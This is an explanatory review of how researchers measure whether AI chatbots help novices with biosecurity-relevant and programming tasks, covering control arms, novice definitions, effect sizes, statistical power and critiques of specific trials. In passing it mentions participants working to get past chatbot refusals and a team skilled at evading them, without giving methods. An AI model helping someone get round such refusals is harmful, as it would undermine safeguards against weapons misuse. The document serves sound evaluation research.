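# Measuring AI uplift to novices: uplift studies, scaffolding, and the gap between single steps and whole tasks

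## What does it mean to say that AI gives a novice uplift?

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves at a task with an AI tool and what they would achieve with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Researchers measure it in uplift studies, in which they give the tool to some people but not others, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Much of this work concerns biosecurity, the effort to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms and toxins. Developers and governments want to know whether a chatbot could help a novice, someone with little or no training in the field, do work that normally takes years of training. Researchers in education and cybersecurity run similar trials.

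### The same person without the tool

A novice can attempt a task for the first time only once, with the AI tool or without it, so researchers have to estimate the other outcome, the counterfactual, from other people. To estimate how novices would do without the tool, they use a control arm, a group who usually have only the internet. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in whether they have the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some writers use "baseline" for a control arm and others for an earlier test of the same people. The two are not interchangeable, because people who repeat a task may improve through practice alone.

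Measured uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, gives internet access without AI as the typical comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a trial with 20 participants that compared how much a new model, Beam, and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan a biological attack. Beam's developer wanted to know the marginal risk of releasing it, meaning the risk it would add to what existing models already pose. That is a reasonable question before a release, but it differs from uplift over the internet, because if both models helped a great deal, and equally, the measured difference would be zero. The developer concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but a comparison between two models cannot establish that without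 an absolute standard for judging the plans or a third group with only internet access.

A model's own score also differs from the uplift it gives novices. Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that evaluators use to test a model, usually with no human participants. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions on one test correctly. Novices with a search engine get 20%, and novices with the model get 50%, so the uplift is 30 percentage points. The model also scores 80% on a second test, but the answers to that one are easy to find online. Novices get 75% without the model and 80% with it, so the uplift is 5 points. The model's score is the same on both tests, so we can't infer the uplift from it.

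For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that studies include three conditions: the person alone with common tools, the model alone, and the person with the model. Comparing the first and third measures uplift. The model-alone condition helps show whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's answer. It can also show whether the model does better without the person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models alone often outscored the novices using them.

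Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines* also objects that "uplift" presumes an improvement, when a tool may make no difference or make people perform worse. Here uplift means the change in either direction, so it can be zero, or negative, as when a chatbot misleads a beginner into wasting a week.

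### Who counts as a novice

Research teams differ on who counts as a novice. Zhang and colleagues accepted people who reported little to no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science, and another 47 had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Half came from biological fields, but 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience.

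A definition of "novice" can require a minimum amount of training as well as a maximum. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set separate limits for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. For biology, a participant must have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but not a degree in the field. For nuclear threats, there is no minimum, and the maximum is two courses. A philosophy graduate who never took a biology course would qualify as a biology novice for Zhang and colleagues but not for Gupta and colleagues.

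This matters because the benefit of a model may depend on what its user already knows. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can put more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a null result among philosophers would be weak reassurance about second-year biologists. (Nor is a novice in biology necessarily a novice with AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had worked on testing language models, and Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in their use before assigning the groups.)

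### Help for the model and help for the person

For someone who has never baked, the whole task of making bread runs from choosing the flour to taking an edible loaf out of the oven. Kneading is a subtask, a single step that an examiner can test and score separately, for example by giving the beginner ready-mixed dough. A beginner can knead well and still fall short of end-to-end success, which means finishing the whole task with no step supplied or skipped.

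A test like this can include two kinds of help, scaffolding and task support. Scaffolding is the software around a model, such as tools, memory, prompts and retry loops, that lets it do more than answer one question. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system with access to a calculator. In the kitchen, scaffolding might be a program that sends the chatbot oven thermometer readings and keeps a record of earlier loaves, so that its advice for the third loaf accounts for the first two. Task support is help built into the test for the person taking it, such as flour already weighed into labelled bowls or a recipe that the examiner has split into numbered steps.

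Scaffolding changes the capability of the AI system. A real user could have the thermometer program too, provided that somebody builds it and the user can operate it. Task support changes the difficulty of the task, and a real user won't have the flour already weighed. A high score obtained with a lot of task support may therefore be weak evidence of what a person could do in an ordinary kitchen.

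Researchers can still have good reasons to provide task support. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues supplied every material the task required, and an expert helped participants move on when they got stuck. They also recommend splitting a procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one, so that every participant tries every step and the researchers learn where failures happen. With this kind of support, however, the completion rate no longer describes unaided people. Most of the control arm at Los Alamos eventually completed the protocol, but the researchers caution that this rate should not count as ground truth because experts had helped.

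Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance out of a model, for instance through better prompts, repeated attempts or better scaffolding. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, that readers of a developer's report often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the testers' technique. In an uplift study, the novice does much of the elicitation and may not know what a good answer would look like.

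Some important work in biology is done on a computer and some in a wet lab, a physical laboratory where people handle biological materials. Wet-lab work relies especially on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down, such as hand skill or an expert's judgement of what went wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish "real uplift", which enables an untrained person to carry out a complex technical task competently, from knowledge-based uplift, which shows up in plans and written answers. Evidence of knowledge-based uplift is not enough to establish whether real uplift occurs.

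### How large is the effect?

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 10 people in the control group and 30 in the AI group finish the task. There are three common ways to state this result.

The absolute difference is 30% minus 10%, or 20 percentage points, so 20 more people finish for every 100 given the tool. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, here 30% divided by 10%, which is 3. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad. The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. Odds are the number who succeed divided by the number who fail, so they are 30/70, or about 0.43, with AI and 10/90, or about 0.11, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.9. When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio, so a reader who reads it as "times more likely" will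 overestimate the effect. The size of the overestimate depends on the success rate without AI, as these invented results with the same risk ratio show.

| Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 90% | 60 points | 3 | 21 |

An uplift ratio is incomplete without the underlying success rates, because a tripling could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

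Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio of this kind as the main measure of harmful uplift: performance with AI divided by performance without it, in any unit. The ratio has no finite value when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the denominator is zero. They treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the tool has made a person capable of something new, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. I would be more cautious about drawing that conclusion from a small study, because if the true success rate without AI is 10%, a control arm of ten people will have no successes about a third of the time.

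The 95% interval guards against reading too much into such accidents. Researchers compute it by a method that, over many repetitions of a study, would produce a range containing the true value about 95 times in 100. The interval shows which true effects fit the data reasonably well. For the invented trial, with its risk ratio of 3, the usual formula gives an interval from about 1.6 to 5.8. With ten people in each group and the same percentages (one success against three), the interval runs from about 0.4 to 24. A risk ratio of 1 means no effect, so the smaller trial's result is consistent with a large benefit, no benefit, or even harm. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found a risk ratio of 0.79 for finishing the core procedure, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That result is consistent with AI having cut completions by three quarters or having more than doubled them.

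### Where the question came from

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training investigated whether chatbots would help non-experts cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had collected enough relevant information for the researchers to warn that such models would make dangerous biology accessible to people with little or no laboratory training.

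The exercise had no control arm, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so nobody knows what the same students would have found in an hour with a search engine. It also did not test whether they could act on what they had read. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, written the same month, Sandbrink (2023) called it an open question whether the chatbots then available taught such subjects better than search engines did. He thought chatbots might eventually do so because they can combine many sources, pitch an explanation at a beginner, and mention things the beginner did not know to ask about.

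For a while, low test scores were somewhat reassuring, since a model that fails a biology exam is unlikely to be a good tutor. But Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 models matched or beat experts on many benchmarks of relevant knowledge, including one on which a model outscored 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. High scores do not measure how much a model would help a novice, however. Several developers released models that year with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, though they had not shown that the models would.

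Scores on single steps can overstate or understate what a novice would achieve. They can overstate it because the test poses a clear question, whereas the novice has to work out what to ask, recognise a good answer, carry it out and connect it to the next step. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. Scores can understate it because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a person can spend hours with several models, troubleshooting and refining a plan, while most benchmarks record one answer to one prompt. A person may also easily solve a problem that stops a model working alone, and in cybersecurity outside testers have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal abilities that pre-release tests had missed. Results for steps and whole tasks can differ even within one study. Hong and colleagues' participants with AI tended to get further through the laboratory procedures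 than the control arm, but no larger share of them completed the core sequence.

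## How is an uplift study designed, and what can its numbers show?

Researchers designing an uplift study choose the participants, the task, the tool and the comparison, and many of these choices raise or lower the measured uplift. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. Six of the 16 mainly concerned biology, and seven examined whether AI could help an attacker. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. The researchers who ran the studies did not expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons, so the public record is incomplete.

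### Threat, participants and assignment

Researchers begin by deciding whose performance they want to predict. In biosecurity this means writing a threat model, a description of an attacker's skills, resources and aims. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that the threat model determines what counts as uplift. For an unskilled person working alone with poor materials, uplift might mean finishing a procedure. For an attacker who needs a certain amount of a product, the quantity produced matters too.

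For safety, researchers replace the dangerous task with a harmless one. If the substitute is so easy that most of the control group succeeds, measured uplift will be low because AI has little room to help. A substitute that resembles a model's training data can raise measured uplift. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to an earlier trial in which programmers built a very basic web server. Giving both groups clear written instructions removes any advantage the AI group would have had in working out a plan.

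Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they decide which of an attacker's characteristics matter and look for volunteers who share them. In an appendix on uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues warn about two convenient sources of volunteers. An AI company's employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, which would tend to raise the measured uplift if they also get more out of a chatbot. People with security clearances may already know the field and so need less help, which would tend to lower it.

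Motivation also affects the result. A real attacker may persist for months, while a volunteer may give up after a bad afternoon, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest adequate pay and bonuses for reaching milestones. Participants' effort may also depend on which group they are in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes control participants who stop trying because they resent not having the tool, which raises measured uplift, and others who work harder to prove they don't need it, which lowers measured uplift.

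Researchers assign participants to groups at random because, if participants could choose, those who chose AI would probably be more technically skilled or more motivated. The researchers would then mistake some of that advantage for an effect of the tool. Chance can still produce unequal groups, especially small ones, so *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring participants' subject knowledge and AI experience beforehand, then randomising separately among people with similar levels of each.

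### AI in the control arm

The more help the control group can get from ordinary resources, the lower the measured uplift. Some of that help may now come from AI. Search engines show AI-written summaries with their results, and many web pages contain AI-written text, so control participants can read a chatbot's answer without opening a chatbot. They can also use a commercial chatbot at home or get advice from someone in the AI group. The control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug so easily.

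Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, but one in five people in the control arm uses it anyway. The control arm's success rate is then 14%, so the absolute difference falls from 20 percentage points to 16 and the risk ratio from 3 to about 2.1. The comparison therefore understates the tool's effect.

Whether AI summaries count as leakage depends on the research question. They contaminate the control arm if researchers want to compare AI with an internet that has no AI in it, but they belong there if the question is what a new model adds to the resources people already have. Becker and colleagues prohibited generative AI in their control condition but allowed search engines, which they acknowledged sometimes use AI. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of "2023 level online resources" as an attempt to exclude AI, though parts of the internet have changed since 2023. Researchers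 can block particular search engines or supply monitored devices. They could also run two control arms, one with today's search engines and one with AI filtered out, but they would need more participants.

### Training, time and scoring

People who don't know how to use a tool will get less from it, so poor training lowers measured uplift. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a 2022 trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which the AI group received a one-minute introductory video. Laboratory novices may not realise they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, although some rely on it so heavily that they forget they can search the internet.

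Training participants can also inflate measured uplift. If only the AI group attends a lesson, and the lesson teaches some biology, the study will attribute the effect of the teaching to the tool. Giving both groups the same lesson largely avoids this problem. Safeguards that make a model refuse questions lower uplift, while access to several models may raise it because people can check one against another. An online model may also change during the trial. Of the difficulties Paskov and colleagues list, this is the only one they rate as having little or no precedent in earlier kinds of trial, since a drug does not normally change halfway through a medical trial.

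The effect of the time limit is harder to predict. A short limit can raise uplift if a chatbot helps beginners get started, and a longer one may give the control group time to catch up. But a longer limit also gives the AI group time to learn to use the chatbot. McCaslin and colleagues caution that effects over days may differ greatly from effects over weeks or months.

Researchers then need an outcome that reflects the ability they care about. If graders reward long and fluent answers, AI may raise scores without making the answers more accurate. Becker and colleagues similarly criticize trials that measure programmers' output in lines of code, because AI can make code longer without adding functionality. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing one primary outcome before the trial begins.

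Participants know whether they have a chatbot, but graders don't have to. A grader who expects AI to help may mark the AI group generously, which would inflate the measured uplift. In blinded scoring, researchers remove identifying information and shuffle the answers before grading. This works less well for written answers, because the style of AI-written text may still reveal which group an answer came from. A grader's expectations have less effect when a laboratory instrument measures the outcome.

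Researchers preregister a study by recording the hypotheses, the primary outcome and the planned analysis before collecting data. Without preregistration, they can try several analyses and report the one with the largest effect. A developer who hopes to show that a product is safe is tempted to report the smallest effect instead, so the direction of the bias depends on who runs the study. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes host a secure register for studies whose methods are too sensitive to publish.

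Researchers also have to decide how to count people who ignore their assignment. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used AI. Suppose a trial assigns 100 people to AI and 100 to a control group, and 16 people succeed in the AI group and 10 in the control group. The difference of 6 percentage points measures the effect of offering people AI.

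Now suppose that only 60 people in the AI group used the tool, and that 14 of them (23%) succeeded, compared with two of the 40 non-users. Dividing the 6-point difference between the two arms by the 60% who used the tool gives an estimated effect of 10 points. This is the effect on compliers, people who use AI if and only if the trial assigns them to it. The estimate assumes that nobody in the control arm used AI and that being in the AI group did not affect the non-users. Comparing only the users with the whole control arm would give 13 points, which is too high. The non-users' low success rate suggests that the people who used AI were more capable or diligent to begin with.

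*Principles and Guidelines* recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis, with the complier estimate as a check. In a biosecurity study, the complier estimate may be closer to the effect on a determined attacker, who would presumably use the tool.

### The same people twice, or separate groups

The Copilot trial split 95 professional programmers into two groups and gave everyone the same task. Researchers can instead have each participant work both with and without AI. People vary widely in ability, and comparing each person with themselves removes most of that variation. If people's scores with and without AI correlate at 0.5, this design needs about a quarter as many participants as one with separate groups.

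Testing each participant both with and without AI suits novices poorly. Beginners who start with a chatbot carry what they learned into their attempt without it, which lowers measured uplift. If everyone works without AI first, practice improves the later AI results and raises measured uplift. Researchers can randomise the order and use two different tasks of similar difficulty, but some learning will still carry over. For a long laboratory procedure, separate groups are usually safer.

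The carry-over problem is smaller for experts doing familiar work. Becker and colleagues, at the research organisation METR, recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, averaging about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so participants' opinions are a poor substitute for measurement.

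A follow-up trial had a selection problem. METR (2026) reports that, starting in August 2025, it collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI appeared to reduce task time by 18% for these ten, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these figures unreliable because more developers were declining to take part, as they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection problem worse.

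In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, or 26% of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds those two tasks, AI saves eight of the remaining 80 hours, or 10%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the withheld tasks never entered the trial. The estimate may be accurate for the tasks in the trial and still be much too low for the developer's work as a whole.

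Dropout after assignment is more damaging because it can make the two conditions unlike each other. One developer in the follow-up completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. If people abandon the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones look quick, and the measured benefit of AI shrinks. (*Principles and Guidelines* gives an example in which struggling control participants leave and claims that this inflates the effect of AI. It would normally do the reverse, since the control participants who stay are the better ones. But if researchers count dropouts as failures, more dropouts in the control arm would raise measured uplift.)

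METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of the size. Timing was also a problem because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on a complex task and estimated that AI shortened the work by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. A fixed task stops people from withholding the work they most want AI for, though it may not resemble their usual work. METR could also assign each developer to one condition for the whole trial, but even more people might then refuse to take part because they could have to work without AI throughout. Future trials with novices could have the same problem if people used to chatbots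 refuse to join a control arm.

### How many people does a trial need?

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. By convention, researchers count an effect as detected if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when the tool made no difference. This significance threshold is usually written as p < 0.05. Many researchers aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the effect.

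Suppose that AI doubles the share of novices who complete a task. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the 5% threshold and 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 40%, the rest of the formula is 0.40 divided by 0.04, or 10, so each group needs about 79 people. For a rise from 5% to 10%, it is 0.1375 divided by 0.0025, or 55, so each group needs about 432. The risk ratio is 2 in both cases, but the second trial must be more than five times as large because the absolute difference is 5 percentage points instead of 20.

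Stricter standards require larger groups, as the last two columns show.

| True success rates | 5% threshold, 80% power | 0.5% threshold, 80% power | 5% threshold, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 79 per group | 134 per group | 130 per group |
| 5% and 10% | 432 per group | 733 per group | 715 per group |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 per group | 3,928 per group | 3,834 per group |

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the 0.5% threshold for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% threshold but want 95% power, because they consider missing a dangerous effect worse than raising a false alarm. A trial that met both standards would need about 200 people per group even to detect the rise from 20% to 40%.

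Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend designing a study to detect the smallest effect that would cause concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25% with 95% power takes only about 77 people per group. But a trial of that size would miss a doubling from 5% to 10% more than three quarters of the time. The fivefold standard therefore makes sense only if a doubling in the number of successful novices would be tolerable, which is a judgement about risk rather than a statistical question.

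The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. Split evenly, that would give roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, and about a one-in-six chance of detecting one from 5% to 10%. (Studies that measure time or scores may have more power, because they learn more from each participant than whether the person finished.)

When success is rare, a null result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Suppose the true success rates are 2% without AI and 8% with it, and each group has 50 people. On average, one person will succeed without AI and four with it. If exactly that happens, the estimated risk ratio will match the true value of 4, but its 95% interval will run from about 0.5 to 35. The researchers would report no statistically significant difference even though AI had quadrupled the success rate. The wide interval in Hong and colleagues'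 laboratory trial left a similar uncertainty.

For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to use an equivalence test when they claim that a model is safe. The researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect of that size. An equivalence test also needs many participants when success is rare. If both groups have a 5% success rate, each needs about 300 people before the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio falls below 2. At a 20% success rate, each needs about 64. Researchers can get more information from a small trial by counting how many steps each person completes, but they then need separate evidence that progress through the steps leads to finishing the task.

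### Describing behaviour or testing hypotheses

In their December 2025 pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked two groups of five novices to carry out a harmless three-day procedure. The AI group could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the control group could use only non-AI internet resources. Everyone who failed could try again. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the control group completed all three days. After two attempts, four people in the AI group and three in the control group had done so. A final laboratory test confirmed the product for three people in the AI group and two in the control group.

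These numbers can't establish whether AI helped. Four people succeeded on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. The gap between the groups also shrank from two people to one after the second attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for statistical significance. They describe the results as "consistent with skills-based uplift", but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

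Romero-Severson and colleagues go further, arguing that uplift studies should not try to test hypotheses at all. In their view, people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They also don't think regulators currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would prefer studies to record in detail how people use AI, what mistakes they make and where they get stuck, and to give these observations as much weight as success rates.

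Their own observations show why this can be useful. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. They found it distracting, and it often gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to fix this problem, but some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. Success rates alone would not have revealed either problem. Developers could use this kind of information to improve an assistant or decide which instructions a safeguard should block.

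Observing only the AI group can't show what those people would have done without AI. A participant who makes ten mistakes with a chatbot might have made 20 without one. *Principles and Guidelines* argues that random assignment is the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available. Recruiting larger groups helps because differences between people tend to even out.

Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for the number of participants. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group. But 100 beginners who each try once are very different from one person who tries 100 times and learns from every failure. Unlike a power calculation, the rule also doesn't show how large a difference between the groups the researchers could detect.

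A trial can include both kinds of evidence. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain why an effect occurred. A ten-person pilot is best used for description, which can help researchers design a better trial. Researchers need a larger comparison to estimate how much AI helps novices.

Readers also need to know how researchers obtained their result. McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on what to report, based on interviews with practitioners, although their formal reporting standard covers only benchmarks. Researchers should explain how they chose the task, defined a novice and recruited participants, and what the sample was large enough to show. They should report what AI training participants received, which models they used, and whether safeguards or extra software were in place. They should also disclose rule-breaking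 and accidents, such as one participant contaminating a shared workspace and spoiling another's samples.

*Principles and Guidelines* suggests stating a finding in one sentence that includes the people, task, comparison, effect and period. For METR's first trial, that sentence might be "Among 16 experienced programmers working on familiar projects between February and June 2025, permission to use AI increased the time per task by 19% (interval 2% to 39%), compared with having search engines but no generative AI." This wording makes it harder to mistake the result for a finding about beginners, unfamiliar projects or later AI tools.

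## Do people write better plans with a model than with a search engine?

In a planning trial, participants write out how they would carry out a task, and experts score the result. These trials measure knowledge-based uplift. They involve no laboratory work, so researchers can use them to study planning for biological attacks. Two trials published in early 2024 found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbots of 2023. In some later trials, people with newer models scored much higher than people with only the internet, though their plans still contained serious errors.

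### The first two studies

In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 teams of researchers to play attackers and write a plan. The main comparison covered 12 teams, three for each of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot from summer 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

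A plan needs both sound biology and sound logistics, so the researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

Plans from teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for teams without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The published statistics imply a 95% interval for the chatbot's effect from roughly 1.3 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. No plan came close to 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

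The results of the remaining three teams suggest that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Two teams with little experience of biology or chatbots came last and third from last, although both had a chatbot. They were the closest to novices in the study, but no similar team worked with only the internet, so we can't tell from their scores whether the chatbot helped. The top score, 5.24, went to a team skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals. Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. The experts also scored this plan without the panel discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

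OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of individuals rather than teams. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. The graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4.

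On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points, although OpenAI cautions that people with a chatbot may simply have written more. None of these differences was statistically significant.

These results don't show that experts gain more from a model than beginners do. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

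Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both experiments had such extensive limitations that they were more useful as guides to further research than as definitive findings.

### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

OpenAI used five measures on each of five tasks. If researchers run 25 independent tests at the 5% threshold and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is about 72%. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 25 tests would have to reach p < 0.002. After a correction of this kind, none of OpenAI's results were significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

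Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that this was the wrong test. He argued that the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and that a single planned test needs no correction. He also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin flips all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance.

The coin comparison overstates the evidence, because the same people did all five tasks. If chance had put slightly more able experts in the GPT-4 group, they would probably have done better on every task. But Marcus has a good case on the main test. If OpenAI had committed beforehand to total accuracy as its primary outcome, it would have had no reason to correct that result for the other comparisons. OpenAI noted that missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason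 to avoid such a strict test.

They also disagree about thresholds. An average can rise without anyone coming close to a working answer, so OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again no difference was significant. Marcus considers the cutoff arbitrary and points out that it discards information, since a rise from 4 to 7 doesn't change the count. Nobody knows which score in the study corresponds to a dangerous level of real-world ability.

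Marcus then points to one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the cutoff, compared with one of the 25 without it, and suggests that GPT-4 may have made success four times as likely. But there were only five successes in total, and if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of them would still fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.5 to 33. Marcus also picked this task after seeing the results, and a Bonferroni correction makes sense for that kind of comparison.

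OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". "At most" is too strong for a study that, by OpenAI's account, could detect only very large effects. I think the study is better read as weak evidence that GPT-4 helped than as evidence that it didn't.

### Points and fatal errors

A scoring rubric lists what graders should look for in an answer, with points for each item. It makes grading more consistent and lets graders give credit for partial progress.

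Suppose a rubric for a bread-making plan has ten items, each worth one point: flour, water, salt, yeast, kneading, rising, shaping, oven temperature, baking time and how to tell when the loaf is done. Someone with a search engine writes a sketchy plan that gets only the first three items right and scores 3. Someone with a chatbot writes a detailed plan that scores 9 but includes mixing the yeast with boiling water, which kills it. The second plan scores three times as high, but neither will produce a loaf that rises.

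The table gives two invented trials with ten people in each group. A plan works only if it gets all ten items right.

| | Average score without AI | Average score with AI | Ratio of scores | Working plans without AI | Working plans with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes at least one fatal error | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Most people are one item short | 9.1 | 9.5 | 1.04 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

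In the first trial, the average score triples with AI, but nobody produces a working plan. In the second, the average barely changes, but success is five times as common because five people get the last item right instead of one. A ratio of rubric scores therefore doesn't measure how many times more likely people are to succeed.

The ratio also depends on how the rubric's writers divide up the task. Suppose the control group averages 2.5 points out of 10 and the AI group 6.3, a ratio of about 2.5. If the writers add ten easy items that everyone gets right, the same plans average 12.5 and 16.3 out of 20, and the ratio falls to 1.3.

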